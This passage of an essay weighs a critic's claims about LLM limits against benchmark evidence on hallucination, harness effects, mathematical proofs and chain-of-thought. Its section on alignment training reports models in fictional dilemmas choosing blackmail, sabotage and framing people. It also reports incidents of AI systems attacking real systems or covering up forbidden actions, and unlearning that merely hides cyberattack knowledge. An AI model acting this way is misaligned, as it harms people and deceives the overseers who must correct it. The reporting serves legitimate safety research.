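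The philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie call what these models do "simulated reasoning" and count it as a form of reasoning, though they agree with the sceptics that it is brittle and lacks grounding in the world. Wierda could accept nearly all of their description and still not call it reasoning.

### Wide AI as better automation

In *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (Mind Matters, September 2025), Erik J. Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, calls LLMs an obvious innovation but no path to AGI. He introduced the term "Wide AI" in the previous part of the essay, *Surprise* (Mind Matters, 2025), as what "I (following others) call Wide AI", without naming the others. Wierda may be one of them, but nothing in Larson's text shows it. Larson uses the term for systems with a broad conversational range built on large neural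 networks, which is narrower than Wierda's category.

Larson argues that all AI begins with two engineering decisions: how to represent the problem in a form a computer can handle, and what steps to apply to it. A chess program works on a tree of possible moves, and an LLM works on a sequence of tokens. Larson says these decisions already narrow the problem, so a chess program can't play checkers and an LLM can only imitate more widely.

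The comparison with chess is weak. A tree of chess moves can represent only chess, but a sequence of tokens can represent chess games, computer programs, contracts and proofs. Fixing the representation therefore restricts an LLM far less than it restricts a chess program. Larson also took the disappointing reception of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 as a sign that scaling had reached its limits, but that was only one release.

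Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies the use of AI, looked at similar systems five months before Larson and suggested the name "Jagged AGI". In the passage that Willison quoted, Mollick describes models that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others, and says it often takes a human expert to tell which areas are which. Larson would agree about the unreliability. But Mollick also says that a model can perform a wide range of tasks "that it is not specifically trained on". If that is true of more than a few tasks close to its training, the word "automation" understates what the model does.

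## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Part of this dispute is about what words such as "reasoning" and "general" mean, and no experiment will settle that part. But Wierda and the people who count add-ons as progress should also expect different experimental results on how often models guess, how much they can do without outside software, whether the steps they write out matter, and how widely they can apply what they learn in training.

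### Guessing and exaggerating

Wierda holds that errors are a normal product of estimating the next token. If he is right, a model should keep giving fluent wrong answers when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, and further training should reduce them only slightly. If further training really changes the model, at least some models should have learned to answer "I don't know" in those cases.

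Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions about what a model can recall from its parameters. One of the scores, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, covers only the questions that the model fails to get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The model declined to answer most of the remaining questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

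The gap affects how often a model gives a user false answers. If two imaginary models each get 600 of 1,000 questions right, the one with a 59% rate gives 236 wrong answers, so 28% of the answers it gives are false. The one with a 4% rate gives 16 wrong answers, so fewer than 3% of its answers are false.

The rate measures how willing a model is to guess, not how much it knows. GPT-6.2 Astra got the second-highest share of questions right of all models. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' overview of its tests, at 1%, which it can only achieve by declining to answer almost everything it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Argon is a better example because it is a strong model overall, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes its gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

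All of these models predict tokens, so a spread from 4% to 59% means that next-token prediction doesn't determine how often a model guesses. The incentives in training probably matter more. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of being right. If only correct answers score points, guessing always raises its expected score. AA-Omniscience's main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a guess adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. Training under a rule like this rewards a model for declining when it is unsure. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark launched in late 2025, and the best scored 13. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44, although the firm has revised the test since its launch.

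This counts against the idea that frequent guessing is a fundamental limit. It fits better with Wierda's claim about users, since one of the most knowledgeable models still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't get right, and its guesses look like its other answers. Questions from fields that a company's training had neglected would be a harder test. If Argon's guessing rate jumped there, its training would have reduced the problem only in familiar fields.

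A 2025 study of summaries is closer to what Wierda tested with the pension paper. Uwe Peters of Utrecht University and Benjamin Chin-Yee of Western University and Cambridge collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that six of the ten systematically exaggerated the original claims, often by changing the tense, so that a treatment that "was effective in this study" became one that "is effective". Chatbots were nearly five times as likely as human writers to generalise broadly from the same texts. Adding an instruction to the context to avoid inaccuracies made exaggerated conclusions nearly twice as likely.

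The models in the study are now old, and the newest are from GPT-4o's generation. Those newest models did worse than their predecessors. Peters suggests that human feedback may be one reason, because people may have preferred answers that sounded helpful and widely applicable. If so, an add-on helped create this fault, and the fault is weak evidence of the base model's limits.

Omissions like the one Wierda noticed still occur. On a test of software questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor, and Artificial Analysis found it more likely to leave out key facts. Repeating Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison on current models, using papers published after those models were trained, would show whether summaries in general have improved.

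### One model, two test setups

A new model tested without outer software should perform about as well as older models did if most of the progress came from that software, but should keep most of its lead if the progress is in the parameters.

ARC-AGI-3, the third of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, allows such a comparison. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player must work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%.

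In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's best scores in two setups. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% in an adapted setup that also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it grows long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
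|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, matters a great deal in the standard setup but hardly at all in the adapted one. This may be because the model loses its earlier reasoning in the standard setup and has to work things out again at every turn. The adapted runs were also cheaper.

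OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score, much as Google had used the voting score for Gemini. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that the result belongs to the harness, the software around the model. The model's parameters were the same in both setups, so the difference of about 37 points does come from the harness. But the harness contained no solver and no hints about the games. It let the model keep work it had already done.

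The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that it needed the adapted setup. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. So within eight months, scores in the standard setup rose by about 70 points, and the adapted setup added another 30. Practice may explain some of the 70, since ARC Prize lets anyone play some of the games, and companies can train models on similar ones. Running the models from March in the adapted setup would further separate the models' contribution from the setup's. If their scores stayed near zero, the adapted setup would help only models that can already work out a game.

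None of this persuaded Gary Marcus that AGI had arrived. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and is pleased that it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact symbolic form, a method he has advocated for years. But he doesn't know how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The result also doesn't affect Wierda's point about learning, because although GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, what it learned about a game existed only in its context.

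Language models were tested with even less outer software on the problems of the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. An experimental OpenAI model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the teenage contestants, with no internet or tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had three former medallists grade the proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score from the Olympiad's own graders, also working in ordinary language and within the time limit. Google had helped it through the context, with general tips and access to a collection of good solutions to other problems. Deep Think also follows several lines of reasoning at once.

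No calculator or proof checker can account for these medals. OpenAI's result in particular must have come mostly from training and the long chains of reasoning it produced. Wierda's description of companies engineering around the model doesn't fit that result well, although he could still say that the model was only approximating.

### Written steps and finished proofs

Whether a reasoning model reasons depends partly on whether it uses its written steps to reach its answer. If it does, damaging those steps should make the answer worse, whereas the answer should often stay the same if the steps only resemble reasoning.

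The study of open models that found many steps had little effect on the answer also found that removing half of the steps barely hurt performance, Quanta Magazine reports. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could sometimes replace readable steps. Dots contain no argument, so the benefit may come from the extra computation that comes with each token. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a working hypothesis close to Wierda's position. He thinks the models perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching, and that the written steps fill the context with text that makes the right answer easier to find. He compares this to mumbling to jog one's memory.

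One way to test whether a model is retrieving a familiar answer is to remove that answer. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) did this with 16 models by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model that had only linked a question to a familiar answer could no longer find that answer and had to rule out the other options. Sánchez Salido and colleagues describe the effects of this small change as strong, which suggests that ordinary exam scores depend a good deal on recall.

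Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects such criticism. He told Quanta that Apple's results on the failures of reasoning models came from a quirk of training, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Outsiders can't easily check the role of the written steps in these models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw text. The companies' own reports suggest that the steps are becoming a poorer guide to whether a model reasons. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the network, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can solve more problems without writing steps, deleting its steps shows less about whether it reasons.

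The results in mathematics are harder to explain as retrieval. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta, the model did this in one shot. When asked whether a proof checker had been involved, Bubeck replied that people don't use one when they reason. The chain of thought OpenAI released was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. It shows the argument, but researchers can't use it to test which of the original steps mattered.

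Claude worked with a mathematician to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who released the proof on 20 November 2026, guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the day after its release.

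If Bubeck's account is right, the unit distance result can't be explained by the use of a checker. The model also couldn't have retrieved a finished solution, because the problem was still open. It may have retrieved many pieces and found a way to join them, which is also how mathematicians write most proofs.

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, avoids the argument over the word "reasoning" by saying that people want a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever they call it. Researchers could easily test this by giving current models a procedure but no tools, as Apple did with the Tower of Hanoi, and lengthening the task until the models fail. If the models still follow the procedure correctly at lengths far beyond those they saw in training, that would be evidence against Kambhampati's hypothesis. If accuracy collapses soon after those lengths, Wierda's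 "approximating" would be a fair description of that skill, however well the same models do on open problems in mathematics.

### How far training carries

If AI companies are patching their models, as Wierda charges, further training should fix the cases it covers and leave similar cases unfixed. Anthropic has published direct evidence on this, but it concerns models' behavior rather than their knowledge.

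In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which a model working on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model chose the harmful act in 22% of trials. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example replies also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

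The model was also trained on conversations in which it advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so it had no bait to refuse. Three million tokens of these conversations had the same effect as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, where Kutasov and colleagues report that training on near-copies hadn't reduced misbehaviour. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

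The near-copies are close to what Wierda means by a patch, and they failed as he would expect. The advice is a counterexample, because its effect extended to situations that looked nothing like the training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly used small and mid-sized models, that their tests cover a finite set of failures, and that the methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

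Seven months later Lindsey, also at Anthropic, was gloomier, writing that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so a perfect score on the fictional dilemmas evidently didn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

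Two studies from Anthropic's fellows programme offer conflicting evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, existing benchmarks could already measure all ten faults.

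In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. By looking at individual neurons, they found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This is the clearest case of further training hiding something about a model, as Wierda says add-ons do, although here it hid an ability rather than a weakness.

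So further training can change behaviour broadly, but companies can't yet rely on it to do so, and they can't tell from a good score on the targeted test whether it has. A fairer trial would have one group train the model and another group, who know nothing about the training, design the situations for testing it.

### Business use since 2024

In May 2024 Wierda doubted that reliable business uses for language models would appear. Programming is a counterexample. Quanta writes that AI agents have transformed software engineering since the autumn of 2025. Kambhampati points out that such systems owe part of their success to ordinary software that guides the model and checks its output.

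The models still fail often on hard tasks. In October, Artificial Analysis reported that the leading model on FrontierCode, a difficult programming test, was Claude Opus 5.5, with a score of 56%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises "a new standard for professional work". But by OpenAI's own figures, the previous Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of office-style computer work, and took around 40 minutes per task.

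Whether that counts as reliable depends on how much work it takes to check the output. Wierda's doubt was wrong for programming, because a software team can run its tests, throw away the failures and still save weeks of work. His doubt still holds for a pension fund that sends its members a summary nobody has compared with the original, because the fund has no such test.
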